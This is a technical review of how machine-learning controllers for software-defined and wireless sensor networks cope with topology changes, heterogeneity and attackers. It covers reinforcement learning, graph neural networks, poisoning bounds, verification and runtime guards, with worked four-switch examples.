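# Robustness of machine-learning controllers in software-defined and wireless sensor networks to attackers and changing topologies

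## How learned controllers run these networks, and what can disturb them

A computer network moves data in packets, and a device at each junction chooses the link by which each packet leaves. In a conventional network, each router makes that choice from its own tables, which it builds by exchanging messages with its neighbours. In a software-defined network (SDN), a central program called the controller works out forwarding rules and sends them to all the switches. Wireless sensor networks (WSNs) must also route packets, but with far fewer resources. They consist of many small radio devices, usually battery-powered, that relay one another's measurements to a collection point.

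In both kinds of network, engineers have begun to let trained models make some of these decisions, such as which routes to use, how to split traffic between paths, or when to switch on a radio. A learned controller is one that takes some or all of its decisions from such a model. Its training data come from a particular network, or a simulation of one, under particular traffic. Robustness is how well the controller keeps working when links and nodes come and go, when devices and traffic differ from those in training, and when somebody deliberately feeds it false information.

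### The control loop of an SDN

*Software-Defined Networking* (2014), a survey of the field, defines a software-defined network (SDN) by four properties. First, the switches only forward packets (the data plane) and no longer contain the logic that fills their forwarding tables (the control plane). Second, that logic moves to a controller, which runs on ordinary servers and has a view of the whole network. Third, rules apply to flows, meaning all packets whose header fields match a pattern, so two streams between the same pair of cities can take different routes. Fourth, the network is programmable through applications that run on top of the controller and determine what the rules should achieve.

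In operation this makes a loop:

1. Switches report which of their links are up and how many bytes each has carried. Other machines, often the hosts that send the traffic, report demand.
2. The controller assembles a map of nodes, links and capacities (the topology) and an estimate of how much traffic needs to go from where to where.
3. An algorithm or a trained model turns the map and the estimate into paths, or into shares of traffic for paths that already exist.
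4. The controller installs matching rules on the switches. Traffic shifts, the counters change, and the loop starts again.

Most deployed systems for wide-area networks run this loop on a timer, for example every five minutes, according to *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues, 2026). Between runs, the network keeps using the previous result, so a surge in demand can overload links, and congestion after a failure may last until the next run.

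Faster computation removes only part of this delay, because collecting reports and distributing rules also take time. *MATE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves the decision to the routers at the edge of the network. A central controller still computes the available paths, handles failures and trains the models, but each edge router runs its own small model on local measurements and produces an answer in about 2 to 3 milliseconds. The drawback is that each model receives only local data, although the traffic it steers shares links with traffic steered by other models.

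*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and two universities, describes how operators typically measure demand at the end hosts and assemble the topology from stored models of the network, lists of routers under maintenance, and status signals from the routers themselves. These data pass through dozens of services and millions of lines of code before reaching the controller, and any of these can drop, delay or alter a value, by accident or through an attack.

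### Sensor networks, and controllers inside them

In a sensor network, leaf nodes generate data, relay nodes pass it on, and a root collects it. Energy is the main constraint on the design. A radio uses power while it listens, even when no node is transmitting. The nodes nearest the root drain fastest because they forward packets from all the others.

In *Machine Learning in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Abu Alsheikh, Lin and colleagues (2014) reviewed work from 2002 to 2013. They explained that designers turned to machine learning because a network's surroundings change (soil erosion or rough water can move a node) and designers often lack an accurate mathematical model of them. They also warned that learning uses some of the network's limited energy.

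Radio links also fade. Liao and Shi (2021), in *Design of Link-Quality-prediction-based Software Defined Wireless Sensor Networks*, used a standard fading model in which the chance that a packet arrives falls smoothly with distance. Their nominal range is the distance at which half the packets get through. With their parameters, about 77% of packets arrive at 80% of that range and 28% at 120%. Losses compound over several hops, so a packet that has to cross five links, each at 80% of the nominal range, arrives about 26% of the time without retransmission.

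In a software-defined wireless sensor network (SDWSN), a central controller decides how nodes forward data over wireless links. In Liao and Shi's version, every node periodically broadcasts a short greeting. A node adds a neighbour to its list after hearing a set number of greetings in a row, and removes it after missing a set number. The controller then broadcasts a request for topology, and the nodes answer with their neighbour lists. From these lists it computes a forwarding table for each node and sends the tables out hop by hop. Nodes report any changes to their neighbour lists.

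A software-defined wireless sensor network (SDWSN) uses the same control loop as SDN, but its control messages share an unreliable radio with the data. *Evolving SDN for Low-Power IoT Networks* (Baddeley, Nejabati and colleagues, 2018) describes the tight limits this control must work within. Nodes often have only a few kilobytes of memory. A packet holds at most 127 bytes, and a full set of internet headers can leave only 53 of them for content. Wi-Fi on the same frequencies can block communication with whole branches of the network, and updates to the controller may arrive late or not at all. The controller therefore works from an outdated and partial map of the network, even in good conditions.

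### Traffic engineering on four nodes

Traffic engineering (TE) means deciding how to split traffic between available paths. Ghavidel and colleagues explain their method with a network of four switches. Three links lead into switch 4: one from switch 1 with a capacity of 4 units, and one each from switches 2 and 3 with a capacity of 2. Suppose that switch 1 also has links of capacity 2 to switches 2 and 3. Switch 1 has 4 units of traffic to send to switch 4, and switch 2 has 2 units.

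The traffic matrix lists such demands, with a row for each source and a column for each destination. Here it has a 4 in row 1, column 4, a 2 in row 2, column 4, and zeros elsewhere. The controller can use precomputed paths, called tunnels. From switch 1, these are the direct link and the detours through switch 2 or switch 3, and from switch 2, they are the direct link and the detours through switch 1. *LMTE* (2026) formally defines a TE decision as assigning a share of each demand to each of its tunnels, with the shares for one demand adding up to one.

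A common measure is maximum link utilization (MLU), the load on the busiest link divided by its capacity. Lower is better. If all traffic takes the direct route, the link from 1 to 4 carries 4 units out of 4 and the link from 2 to 4 carries 2 out of 2, so the MLU is 100%. If switch 1 instead sends 2.5 units directly and 1.5 through switch 3, while switch 2 sends 1.5 directly and 0.5 through switch 1, all three links into switch 4 run at 75%. No split can do better, because 6 units have to enter switch 4 over links with a total capacity of 8.

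Ordinary optimization software solves this instantly, but there are two reasons to train a model instead. The computation grows with the number of demands and paths, and the controller has to fix the shares for the next interval before that interval's traffic exists. Chen and colleagues describe earlier systems that map a history of traffic matrices directly to a set of shares, without an explicit forecast. Ghavidel and colleagues argue, however, that learned methods often sacrifice some optimality for speed and can perform poorly in their worst cases.

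### Reinforcement learning

Many learned controllers are trained by trial and error, using reinforcement learning (RL). At each step, the controller receives a description of the network (the state), takes an action, and gets a numerical score for the result (the reward). The learned rule that maps states to actions is called the policy.

Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the quantity to maximize is

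r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

Q-learning is the simplest widely used method. It keeps a table with one value, Q(s, a), for each pair of state s and action a, which estimates the discounted total that follows from taking that action in that state. After each step the program corrects one entry. Jurado-Lasso, Orfanidis and colleagues (2024), in *HRL-TSCH*, give the correction in this form, here with the customary letters:

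Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The term in brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′.

In the four-switch network, the state is the traffic matrix together with the list of working links. The controller can choose "direct", which gives an MLU of 100%, or "spread", which gives 75%. The reward is 1 minus the MLU, so it is 0 for "direct" and 0.25 for "spread". The table starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The entry for "spread" is 0.125 after one trial and about 0.244 after a second. If the traffic never changes, this entry climbs towards 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5, while the entry for "direct" settles at 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the controller learns to choose "spread".

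The gap between the two entries is 0.25, the difference in a single reward. Anyone who raises the reported reward for "direct" by slightly more than 0.25 at every step will reverse the ranking.

Real networks have too many states for a table, so most systems replace it with a neural network that estimates Q. Almasan, Badia-Sampera and colleagues built an SDN controller of this type in *Deep Reinforcement Learning meets Graph Neural Networks* (2019). It receives requests for bandwidth one at a time and places each on one of the four shortest paths between source and destination. The controller earns a positive reward if the request fits on the chosen path; otherwise, the reward is zero and the episode ends. During training, it sometimes picks a path at random so that it can learn when a path it ranks low is actually good.

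In sensor networks, these controllers mostly manage energy use. Many industrial sensor radios follow a schedule of short time slots and hop between channels. The central controller in *HRL-TSCH*, tested in simulation, sets that schedule using one policy to select which link gets a slot and another to select the slot and channel. *RL-ASL* (Jurado-Lasso and Jurado, 2026) leaves the schedule unchanged and gives each node a small Q-table, which the node uses in each slot to select between listening and saving power. Each node tracks when it last heard each neighbour and the average interval between that neighbour's packets.

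Routing can also work this way. In *Energy-Efficient Routing Algorithm for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025), each node chooses where to send packets based on remaining energy, distance to the collection point, number of hops and closeness to congested spots. No node can measure another's battery, so any scheme that ranks neighbours by remaining energy depends on what they report.

### Graph neural networks

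An ordinary neural network requires inputs of a fixed size and order, so if a switch disappears, the input no longer fits. A graph neural network (GNN) avoids this by computing over nodes and links, however many there are.

Almasan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, message passing. Each node k starts with a state h, a list of numbers that describe it. In every round, node k combines its own state with that of each neighbour i through a message function m, adds up the results, and passes the sum M to an update function u:

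M = Σ m(h_k, h_i), summed over the neighbours i of node k

new h_k = u(h_k, M)

Training fixes m and u, and every node uses the same pair. Renumbering the nodes does not change the outcome (permutation invariance), because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Each of the four switches starts with a single number as its state, the traffic that originates there. These numbers are 4, 2, 0 and 0 for switches 1 to 4. In each round, every switch sends its state to its neighbours, then adds half the sum of the states it receives to its own. After one round the states are 5, 4, 2 and 3. Switch 3's state now depends on the traffic at switch 1, its neighbour, but not on the traffic at switch 2, to which it has no link. In the second round switch 3's state becomes 2 + (5 + 3)/2 = 6, which includes a contribution from switch 2 that arrived through switches 1 and 4. After n rounds, a node's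 state reflects the starting states of all nodes within n hops.

Errors spread in the same way. If switch 2 reports a demand of 6 when its actual demand is 2, the state of switch 3 after two rounds is 8 instead of 6, although nobody altered switch 3 or its links.

The controller of Almasan and colleagues keeps a state for each link instead of each node. Each state starts with the link's free capacity, the share of candidate paths that cross the link, and the bandwidth that the action under consideration would add. After several rounds of updates, a final function turns the sum of all link states into one number, the action's Q-value, and the controller chooses the path with the highest Q-value. Such a model can accept a network of any shape, but this does not guarantee good choices on shapes that were absent from its training.

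### Three kinds of disturbance

A topology change alters which nodes and links exist, or what they can carry. Links fail, batteries run out, operators add equipment, and one cut fibre in a bundle reduces a link's capacity. If the link from switch 3 to switch 4 breaks while the controller is spreading traffic, 1.5 of the 6 units cannot reach their destination until something reroutes them.

Heterogeneity covers differences in hardware, radio conditions, link capacity or traffic, either within a network or between the training network and the real one. The wide-area networks that Chen and colleagues consider mix new routers, which can follow an explicit list of waypoints, with old ones that cannot, so the usable paths depend on which routers the operator has upgraded. In a sensor network, a relay with six children handles more traffic than a leaf with none. Changes in traffic matter too. In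 *EnvelopeTC*'s (2026) comparison of link utilization, a learned SDN controller that did well on traffic like its training data lost 6.8 percentage points when the traffic matrices shifted.

An attacker causes trouble on purpose, and can therefore look for the conditions that do the most harm. The controller may be unable to tell a jammer from a dead relay or a fading link, because all three produce the same missing reports.

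### Where an attacker can get in

*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) sorts attackers on data-driven networks by privilege. The weakest attacker controls one or more hosts and can manipulate only the traffic those hosts send and receive. A man in the middle sits on a link and can read, alter, delay or drop what crosses it, but cannot break encryption. An attacker with an operator's privileges can do all this anywhere in the network and can also change its configuration. The table applies the same reasoning to the inputs of a learned controller.

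| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Reported link loads, delays, demands or battery levels | A switch, sensor or host that sends the reports, or a link on which they travel without protection |
| Rewards | The score a model receives while it learns | Usually the measurements behind the score, otherwise the training program |
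| Topology reports | The links and neighbours on the controller's map | A node that reports its neighbours, or a way to forge or relay the messages of link discovery |
| Traffic | The real load on the network | One or more hosts with permission to send |
| Radio channel | Which packets arrive, and when | A transmitter within range |

The controller often computes rewards from measured loads or delays, as Chen and colleagues do with the MLU, so anyone who can falsify those measurements during training can falsify the rewards too. Rewards are therefore less secure than they look in the table, where they seem the best-protected item because they are internal to the controller.

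Attackers can disturb a learned controller most easily through traffic. If they send real packets at disruptive times, every report the controller receives is still accurate, so signatures and cross-checks won't detect the attack. The radio channel is almost as easy to attack. Encryption stops an outsider from forging a sensor's report, but not from transmitting noise over it.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on RL systems, lists the actions and the policy itself as two further targets. In these networks, the actions would be the rules being sent to the switches, and the policy would be the stored model. An attacker who can rewrite either has already defeated the controller's ordinary security, and could compromise a controller with no learned parts just as easily.

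How much the attacker knows also affects how to interpret the experiments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, and black-box if the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and watch the outputs. White-box attacks show how much harm a fully informed attacker could do, while black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do. Meier and colleagues cautiously assume that the attacker knows everything except secrets such as cryptographic keys.

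### Evasion and poisoning

The same taxonomy divides attacks by timing. An evasion attack gives false or manipulated input to a trained model while it is in use. A poisoning attack corrupts the data or rewards that a model is still learning from.

In a controller that uses a Q-table, an evasion attack falsifies the state, so the controller looks up the wrong row. The table itself is unchanged, and the controller's choices return to normal when the false input stops. A poisoning attack changes the table's entries, so the controller can choose a bad action even when it looks up the right row. This damage remains after the attacker has gone, until somebody retrains the model or enough uncorrupted experience overwrites the entries.

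If a controller keeps learning in service, one false measurement can mislead its current decision and then enter the training data for later ones. Freezing the model after training prevents the second effect but also stops the model from adapting. Jurado-Lasso and Jurado give each node a table that they trained in simulation and do not update in the field. A compromised neighbour cannot poison this table, but it can still vary its own timing to make a node sleep through packets. The two researchers place adversarial changes in traffic outside the scope of their work and suggest central reconfiguration or online learning as a complement.

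### Hard conditions and avoidable failures

A bad result under disturbance does not by itself count against a controller, because the disturbance may make a good result impossible. If the link from switch 1 to switch 4 fails, for example, six units of traffic have to enter switch 4 over two links with a combined capacity of 4. Even a perfect controller could not get the MLU below 150%, and at least a third of the traffic would not get through.

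If all the links stay intact but the demands drift from 4 and 2 units to 3.5 and 2.5, the total is still 6, and recalculating the shares would still give 75% utilization. A controller that keeps its old shares puts 1.875 units on the link from 2 to 4, which then runs at 94%. Although 94% is well below 150%, it is the figure that indicates a fault in the controller, because 75% was still achievable.

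These cases differ in regret, which is the gap between what a controller achieved and what a stated reference would have achieved under the same conditions. Regret is zero for an optimal rerouting around the broken link and 19 percentage points for the drifting demands. Many papers report a ratio instead of a gap. Chen and colleagues, for instance, divided their MLU by the optimum from a linear-programming solver, and their MLU was within 10% of that optimum in up to 90.1% of the test cases on one network.

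Krentsel and colleagues reconstructed an outage that shows how heavily a controller's decisions depend on its map of the network. A software update at a large cloud provider introduced a timing bug, and some of the programs that assemble the map stopped waiting for all routers to respond. The resulting map omitted roughly a third of the available capacity. The controller computed the best paths for that map, could not fit all the traffic, and throttled some of it. Simple checks for problems such as an empty map or an empty region did not catch the error. No attacker was involved. Incorrect inputs of this general type were the root cause of more than a third of the provider's major outages between 2019 and 2024.

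That controller had no regret relative to a solver with the same faulty map, but a great deal relative to a solver with the true map. The same is true of the four switches if an attacker erases the link from 3 to 4 from the controller's map. The MLU goes to 100%, which is the best any optimizer could do with that map but 25 points higher than the best the network could achieve.

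## What can be proved before a controller is switched on

A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has seen, while tests on recorded traffic cover only the recorded cases. Most proofs available for learned controllers make narrow assumptions, such as that the controller uses a table instead of a neural network, or that nobody has falsified the measurements it receives.

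### Renumbering the network

Some changes to a network alter nothing physical, such as renaming switches or recomputing the tunnels and listing them in a different order. The best split of traffic stays the same, but a neural network that reads its inputs by position may produce a different split.

Suppose a source has 8 units of traffic to split between link A, which has a capacity of 10, and link B, which has a capacity of 5. The best split puts 5.33 units on A and 2.67 on B, so that both run at 53% of capacity. A neural-network controller trained only on this case can learn to put two thirds of the traffic on whichever link is listed first. If B is listed first, the controller sends it 5.33 units, which is 107% of its capacity.

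In *Transferable Neural WAN TE for Changing Topologies*, AlQiam, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe this weakness in two earlier TE systems. DOTE, an ordinary neural network, reads the entries of the traffic matrix by position and receives no information about nodes, links or capacities. It cannot handle even a transposed matrix, in which every demand runs in the opposite direction, although the best achievable MLU usually stays the same. TEAL uses a GNN for links and tunnels, so renaming nodes does not affect it. But it then concatenates the descriptions of each flow's tunnels and feeds them to an ordinary neural network, which makes it sensitive to the order of the tunnels.

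The property that protects against renumbering is equivariance. Let A be the table of which nodes have links between them, C the table of capacities, and π any renumbering of the nodes. A model f is equivariant if

f(πA, πC) = π f(A, C)

Renumbering the network's nodes and then running the model gives the same result as running the model and then renumbering its output. If the output is a single number, such as a Q-value, this property is permutation invariance.

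Message passing in a GNN guarantees by construction that renumbering the nodes of a network does not change any node's state after any round. AlQiam and colleagues designed their controller, HARP, so that the order of tunnels, and of links within a tunnel, makes no difference either. Ten tunnels can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and if a model unaffected by order splits traffic well for one of them, it does so for all.

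Equivariance does not guarantee a good split. A controller that always splits traffic evenly is equivariant. If both links have a capacity of 10, it splits the demand of 8 into 4 units each, for an MLU of 0.4. If one link then loses half its capacity, that link carries 4 units out of 5 and the MLU rises to 0.8, whereas the best split would give 8/15, or about 0.53. Equivariance only ensures that the controller makes the same mistake whichever link loses capacity. To do better, the model has to take capacity as an input and respond to it correctly, and it then depends on the capacity report being true.

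### Falsified costs in Q-learning

False reports do more lasting damage when a controller learns from them. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, worked out how far an attacker can shift a Q-table by falsifying the costs it learns from. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the best action is now the one with the lowest Q-value. When learning has settled, the table satisfies

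Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the cost of the step, γ is the discount factor, and P is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions available in s′.

Suppose the attacker changes each cost by at most d. Let D be the largest difference between any entry of the honest table and the same entry of the falsified one. If two lists of numbers differ by at most D in every place, their minimums also differ by at most D, and so do averages of those minimums. The right-hand side of the equation can therefore change by at most d from the cost and γD from the future, so that

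D ≤ d + γD, and hence D ≤ d / (1 − γ)

With d = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a Q-value can move by up to 1. The best action's value can rise by 1 while another action's falls by 1, so the bound guarantees that the choice won't change only if the two values differ by more than 2. A controller that looks further ahead is more exposed, because with γ = 0.99 the same falsification can move a Q-value by up to 10.

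The attacker can achieve the full shift if the two actions lead to separate futures, by lowering every reward in one and raising every reward in the other. Often the shift is smaller. In the four-switch example, choosing "direct" or "spread" does not affect the next state, so the two actions share the same future and differ only in their immediate rewards, where "spread" leads by 0.25. Falsifying each reward by 0.1 can narrow that lead to 0.05 but cannot reverse it, even though 0.25 is far below the 2 that the bound requires. Meeting the bound certifies that a choice is safe, but falling short of it does not show that an attack would work.

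Huang and Zhu also derived the exact conditions for an attack to succeed, as linear inequalities on the falsified costs. An attacker who knows the true costs and the transition probabilities can use standard optimization software to find the smallest falsification that produces a chosen policy. In some systems, the attacker can produce that policy by falsifying the costs in only part of the state space, whatever the true costs are elsewhere.

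These results apply to Q-learning with a finite table and a learning rate that shrinks over time in a prescribed way, so they do not cover the fixed rate of 0.5 in the earlier example. They also assume that the attacker reports the same false cost every time a given action is taken in a given state. The theorem does not cover neural networks. It also does not cover false states, which is a serious gap for network controllers because their rewards and states often come from the same measurements.

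### Exp3 and the best fixed action

Exp3, an algorithm for the adversarial bandit problem, does not need consistent rewards. In each round it picks one of K actions and sees only that action's reward, between 0 and 1. An adversary may have set the rewards in any pattern. Poirot and Landsiedel (2020) used Exp3 in *Dimmer* to let sensor nodes learn whether to forward packets. They reasoned that changing radio conditions can be treated as the work of an adversary, because a node cannot rely on past experience alone and has to keep exploring.

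Exp3 gives each action i a weight w, starting at 1, and picks the action with probability

p_i = (1 − ε) w_i / (w_1 + … + w_K) + ε / K

where ε is the share of choices made at random. After receiving reward r for action i, it updates that action's weight:

w_i ← w_i × exp(ε r / (K p_i))

With two radio channels and ε = 0.2, each channel starts with a probability of 0.5. A successful transmission on channel 1 multiplies its weight by about 1.22 and raises its probability to 0.54. Dividing by p_i corrects for how rarely the program tries some actions. If it picks an action one time in ten, each reward from that action counts tenfold, so the estimates are right on average. The ε / K term keeps every probability at 0.1 or more, so the program keeps trying both channels.

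Let G be the total reward of the best single action over the whole run. If the adversary fixes the rewards in advance, the standard result is that Exp3's expected total falls short of G by at most

(e − 1) ε G + (K ln K) / ε

where e is about 2.718. The proof follows the sum of all the weights. This sum can never be smaller than the weight of the best action, which grows with that action's estimated rewards. But the sum can only grow quickly if the program itself is collecting rewards. A high total for the best action therefore forces a high total for the program. With the best setting of ε for T rounds, the shortfall is at most about 2.63 √(T K ln K). For two channels and 10,000 rounds this comes to 310, or 0.03 per round. For 100 rounds it is 31, or 0.31 per round, which is too loose to be of much use.

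The shortfall is a form of regret, measured against the best fixed action. The best sequence of actions would be a stronger reference, but no algorithm can be guaranteed to come close to it. Suppose a jammer tosses a coin each round to decide which of two channels to block. Any algorithm gets through half the time on average, while a sequence chosen with hindsight gets through every time.

The weaker reference, the best fixed channel, can hide avoidable losses. Suppose the jammer blocks channel 1 in odd rounds and channel 2 in even rounds. A node that uses channel 2 in odd rounds and channel 1 in even rounds delivers every packet, while a node that stays on either channel delivers half. A program that also delivers half therefore has no regret by this measure, even though it could have avoided every loss. Regret is also zero if the jammer always blocks both channels, but then no program could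 have delivered more.

The guarantee also applies to the rewards the program receives, which may differ from the true ones. If someone falsifies each reward by up to d, then over T rounds the program's true total can be as much as dT lower than reported, and the best action's true total can be as much as dT higher. This can increase the possible shortfall by as much as 2dT, or 2d per round, however long the program learns.

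### Verifying a trained neural network

Formal verification is the main source of proofs about controllers that use neural networks. A verifier takes a trained neural network, a range of inputs and a rule that the output should obey. It proves that the rule holds throughout the range, returns an input that breaks it, or runs out of time. Most verification work in networking covers video streaming and congestion control, which sets how fast a host sends data. This work shows what verification can do for small neural networks that make decisions, but not yet for one that routes traffic across a whole topology.

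*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presented whiRL 2.0, a verifier for controllers that make repeated decisions. Its predecessor could find violations but could prove properties only under very strong assumptions, such as that a run ends after a few steps. The paper's test cases included Aurora, a congestion controller with a single hidden layer of 48 neurons. Aurora's 30 inputs are three measurements for each of the last ten changes of sending rate.

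Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes reduces its rate even when its measurements indicate excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues proved the weaker property that it will eventually raise the rate if those conditions persist. Their method, k-induction, links k copies of the neural network, each reading a window of measurements one step later than the copy before. The verifier looks for a sequence in which all k copies fail to raise the rate. For k = 2, it proved in a few seconds that no such sequence exists, so Aurora raises its rate at least once in any two consecutive decisions under these conditions.

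Proving that Aurora eventually cuts its rate in poor conditions required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. Conditions counted as poor only if packets left the sender at least twice as fast as they arrived, but with almost no added delay. This describes links with very small buffers, and the proof does not cover the more familiar case of a long queue.

A verifier can also prove that a controller is faulty. For example, one proved that when the queue of DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster, holds identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even if no processor or memory is free. Amir and colleagues also trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, but the versions were not equally robust and misbehaved under different conditions.

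More recent tools can compare a controller's responses across whole ranges of inputs. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) give one copy of a controller any input in the range, give a second copy the same input with a small change, and check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set amount. They applied this to CMARS, which divides radio capacity between groups of users in a mobile network. In a version with 30 units to allocate and a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved the allocation from 3 units to 29. Ordinary measurement noise could cause such a jump, and so could an attacker who found that point and slightly falsified the inputs.

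Verifying a controller over its full range of inputs is still difficult. With a limit of ten minutes per query, Zangooei and colleagues settled most queries for the video controller Pensieve when they restricted each input to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more timed out when they allowed the full range. A version with 27,142 parameters left about 45% fewer queries unresolved than one with 103,174, and earned almost the same reward in training. This is a good reason to keep a controller small if it needs to be verified.

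Further training also caused some rules that had previously held to fail. A proof applies to one fixed set of weights, so a controller that keeps learning while in use needs a new proof after every update.

### The closed loop

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, argue that a controller and the network it steers form a loop too complex to verify. Proving anything about the throughput of a learned congestion controller would require a formal model of its neural network, the operating system's packet timing, the acknowledgements, the queues and the changing links, over hundreds of round trips. They instead search for damaging conditions, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage but cannot rule out something worse.

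The objection is convincing for throughput, but less so for the properties that Amir and colleagues proved for Aurora. Those proofs need almost no model of the network, because they apply to any network that produces the stated measurements. However, they do not show whether raising the rate will cause congestion and end the excellent conditions.

One response is to use the verifier during training. The framework *C3*, since renamed *Canopy* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), does this for Orca, which controls the congestion window, the amount of data a host may have in transit. An ordinary algorithm computes the window, and Orca's neural network multiplies it by a factor between one quarter and four. Yang and colleagues trained one model not to enlarge the window after sustained high delay or shrink it after sustained low delay, and another to change the window by no more than 1% in response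 to 5% noise in the measured delay.

The verifier passes intervals through the neural network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − 3y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. If the rule is that the output must never be negative, the check fails. But suppose x and y both depend on the same delay, so that y always equals x − 0.3. The true range is then 0.3 to 0.5, so the failure is a false alarm. Splitting the delay range in half and checking each half separately gives 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.6, which proves the rule. Using more pieces gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

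A plain pass or fail gives a learning program little to work with, so Yang and colleagues used the share of the computed range that obeys the rule. In the first check above this share is 0.9. They then trained on a mixture of the usual reward R and this score V:

(1 − λ) R + λ V

with λ = 0.25 in their preferred version. This steers the controller towards provable behaviour without guaranteeing it, and in tests the rules held in full on between 44% and 71% of time steps. Each certificate also varies only the delay and keeps the other inputs at the values just measured. It therefore applies to a situation the controller has actually reached, and cannot settle in advance how the controller will behave elsewhere.

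*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) goes further by training a controller together with a proof about the closed loop itself. The method relies on contraction, meaning that different trajectories of the system draw closer together over time. However, the paper belongs to general control theory, and such proofs need equations for the system under control, which Hè and colleagues consider impossible to obtain for a packet network.

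It is also possible to leave the neural network unproved and restrict what it can do. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, place a runtime guard between the model and the switch. The guard accepts any proposed action, checks it against a limit on queue length, and if necessary replaces it with the nearest action that respects the limit. If q is the current queue, A the most that can arrive in the next interval and Q the limit, the switch has to remove at least

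q + A − Q

If a queue holds 60 units, at most 30 more can arrive and its limit is 80, the controller must remove at least 10. If the model proposes removing only 4, a guard raises this to 10. This keeps the queue within its limit whatever the model proposes, so the limit can be proved to hold without analyzing the neural network.

Old measurements make the requirement stricter. Suppose the reading of 60 is two intervals old. Up to 60 more units could have arrived since then, and the switch has removed 20 in each interval, so the queue could now hold 60 + 60 − 40 = 80 units, and the guard has to remove 30. Bilal and colleagues extend the proof to chains of queues, where each queue passes on an upper limit for what it will send. If traffic can loop back, the proof needs a further condition to stop these limits from growing with each pass around the loop.

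The guarantee keeps every queue within its limit but does not ensure that packets are delivered, because dropping a packet counts as removing it from the queue. The guarantee holds only if the switch provides a known minimum of the service the guard requests. Bilal and colleagues tested the guard only in simulation and left Linux and hardware experiments for later.

An attacker can break the remaining assumptions. If more traffic arrives than the declared maximum, the guard records a breach, which the operator can see, and withdraws its guarantee for that interval. But a compromised switch can under-report its queue without triggering a warning. If it reports 40 units instead of 60, the formula gives 40 + 30 − 80 = −10, so the guard certifies an action that removes nothing. The real queue can then reach 90, above its limit of 80.

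## Experiments on recorded traffic with changed topologies

Researchers replay recorded traffic to measure how well a neural network splits traffic across a whole topology after a link fails or an operator adds a router, which the proofs so far do not cover. They train a controller on the earlier part of a record of a real network's traffic matrices, often one every 5 or 15 minutes. They then calculate how it would have handled the later part on a changed topology, after removing links, reducing capacities, recomputing tunnels or switching to a different network. Without sending any packets, a program applies the controller's shares to each traffic matrix, adds up the load on every link and finds the MLU. An optimizer finds the lowest possible MLU for the same traffic on the same topology.

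The usual score is the controller's MLU divided by the optimizer's. A score of 1 means no regret, and 1.10 means that the busiest link is 10% busier than it needs to be. The score doesn't show whether the network is too overloaded for any controller to avoid dropping packets. If the best possible MLU is 150%, a controller can score 1 while its busiest link drops a third of its packets.

The evidence so far differs for three claims that are easily confused. There is strong evidence that a controller can cope with correctly reported link failures in the network it trained on. There is good but narrow evidence that it can keep up as that network grows and the operator adds routers and recomputes tunnels, and weak evidence that it can work on a network it did not train on.

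### Routing agents that accept any network

Early work aimed to make controllers transfer to new networks, but used synthetic rather than recorded traffic. In 2019, Almasan and colleagues built an RL controller around a GNN and had it place bandwidth requests on networks it had never trained on. An ordinary neural network outputs a choice such as "path 3 of 4", but which route that refers to depends on the network.

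Almasan and colleagues instead represent the choice of path as values on the links. To evaluate a path, they mark each of its links with the size of the request and put zeros on all the others. For a request of 8 units from node 1 to node 5 through nodes 2 and 3, the links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–5 get the mark for 8. Requests come in only three sizes (8, 32 and 64 units), so the mark is a vector of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that size. Since the state and the action are both numbers on links, the same model can score a path on any network.

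The researchers trained the GNN controller on one network with 14 nodes. On Geant2, which has 24 nodes, it did better than an earlier RL controller in about 60% of 1,000 runs, even though the earlier controller had trained on Geant2. When both had trained only on the 14-node network, the GNN controller scored over 45% higher in 80% of the runs. It also kept its relative score on Geant2 as the researchers removed up to ten links, and did well on 136 other topologies from the Internet Topology Zoo, a public collection of network maps.

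Almasan and colleagues selected these 136 topologies by criteria rather than at random. They kept those with an average of two to four links per node (the training network has three) and left out rings and stars, which offer few alternative routes. They scored controllers against an idealized rule that divides each request among the four candidate paths in proportion to free capacity. This rule is not an optimizer, so the scores do not show how much better a controller could have done.

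*ENERO* (Almasan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar controller to traffic engineering and compared it with a stronger reference. Enero selects some of the demands that cross the five busiest links and routes each through an intermediate node it chooses. A search program then tries small changes to the result and keeps those that lower the MLU.

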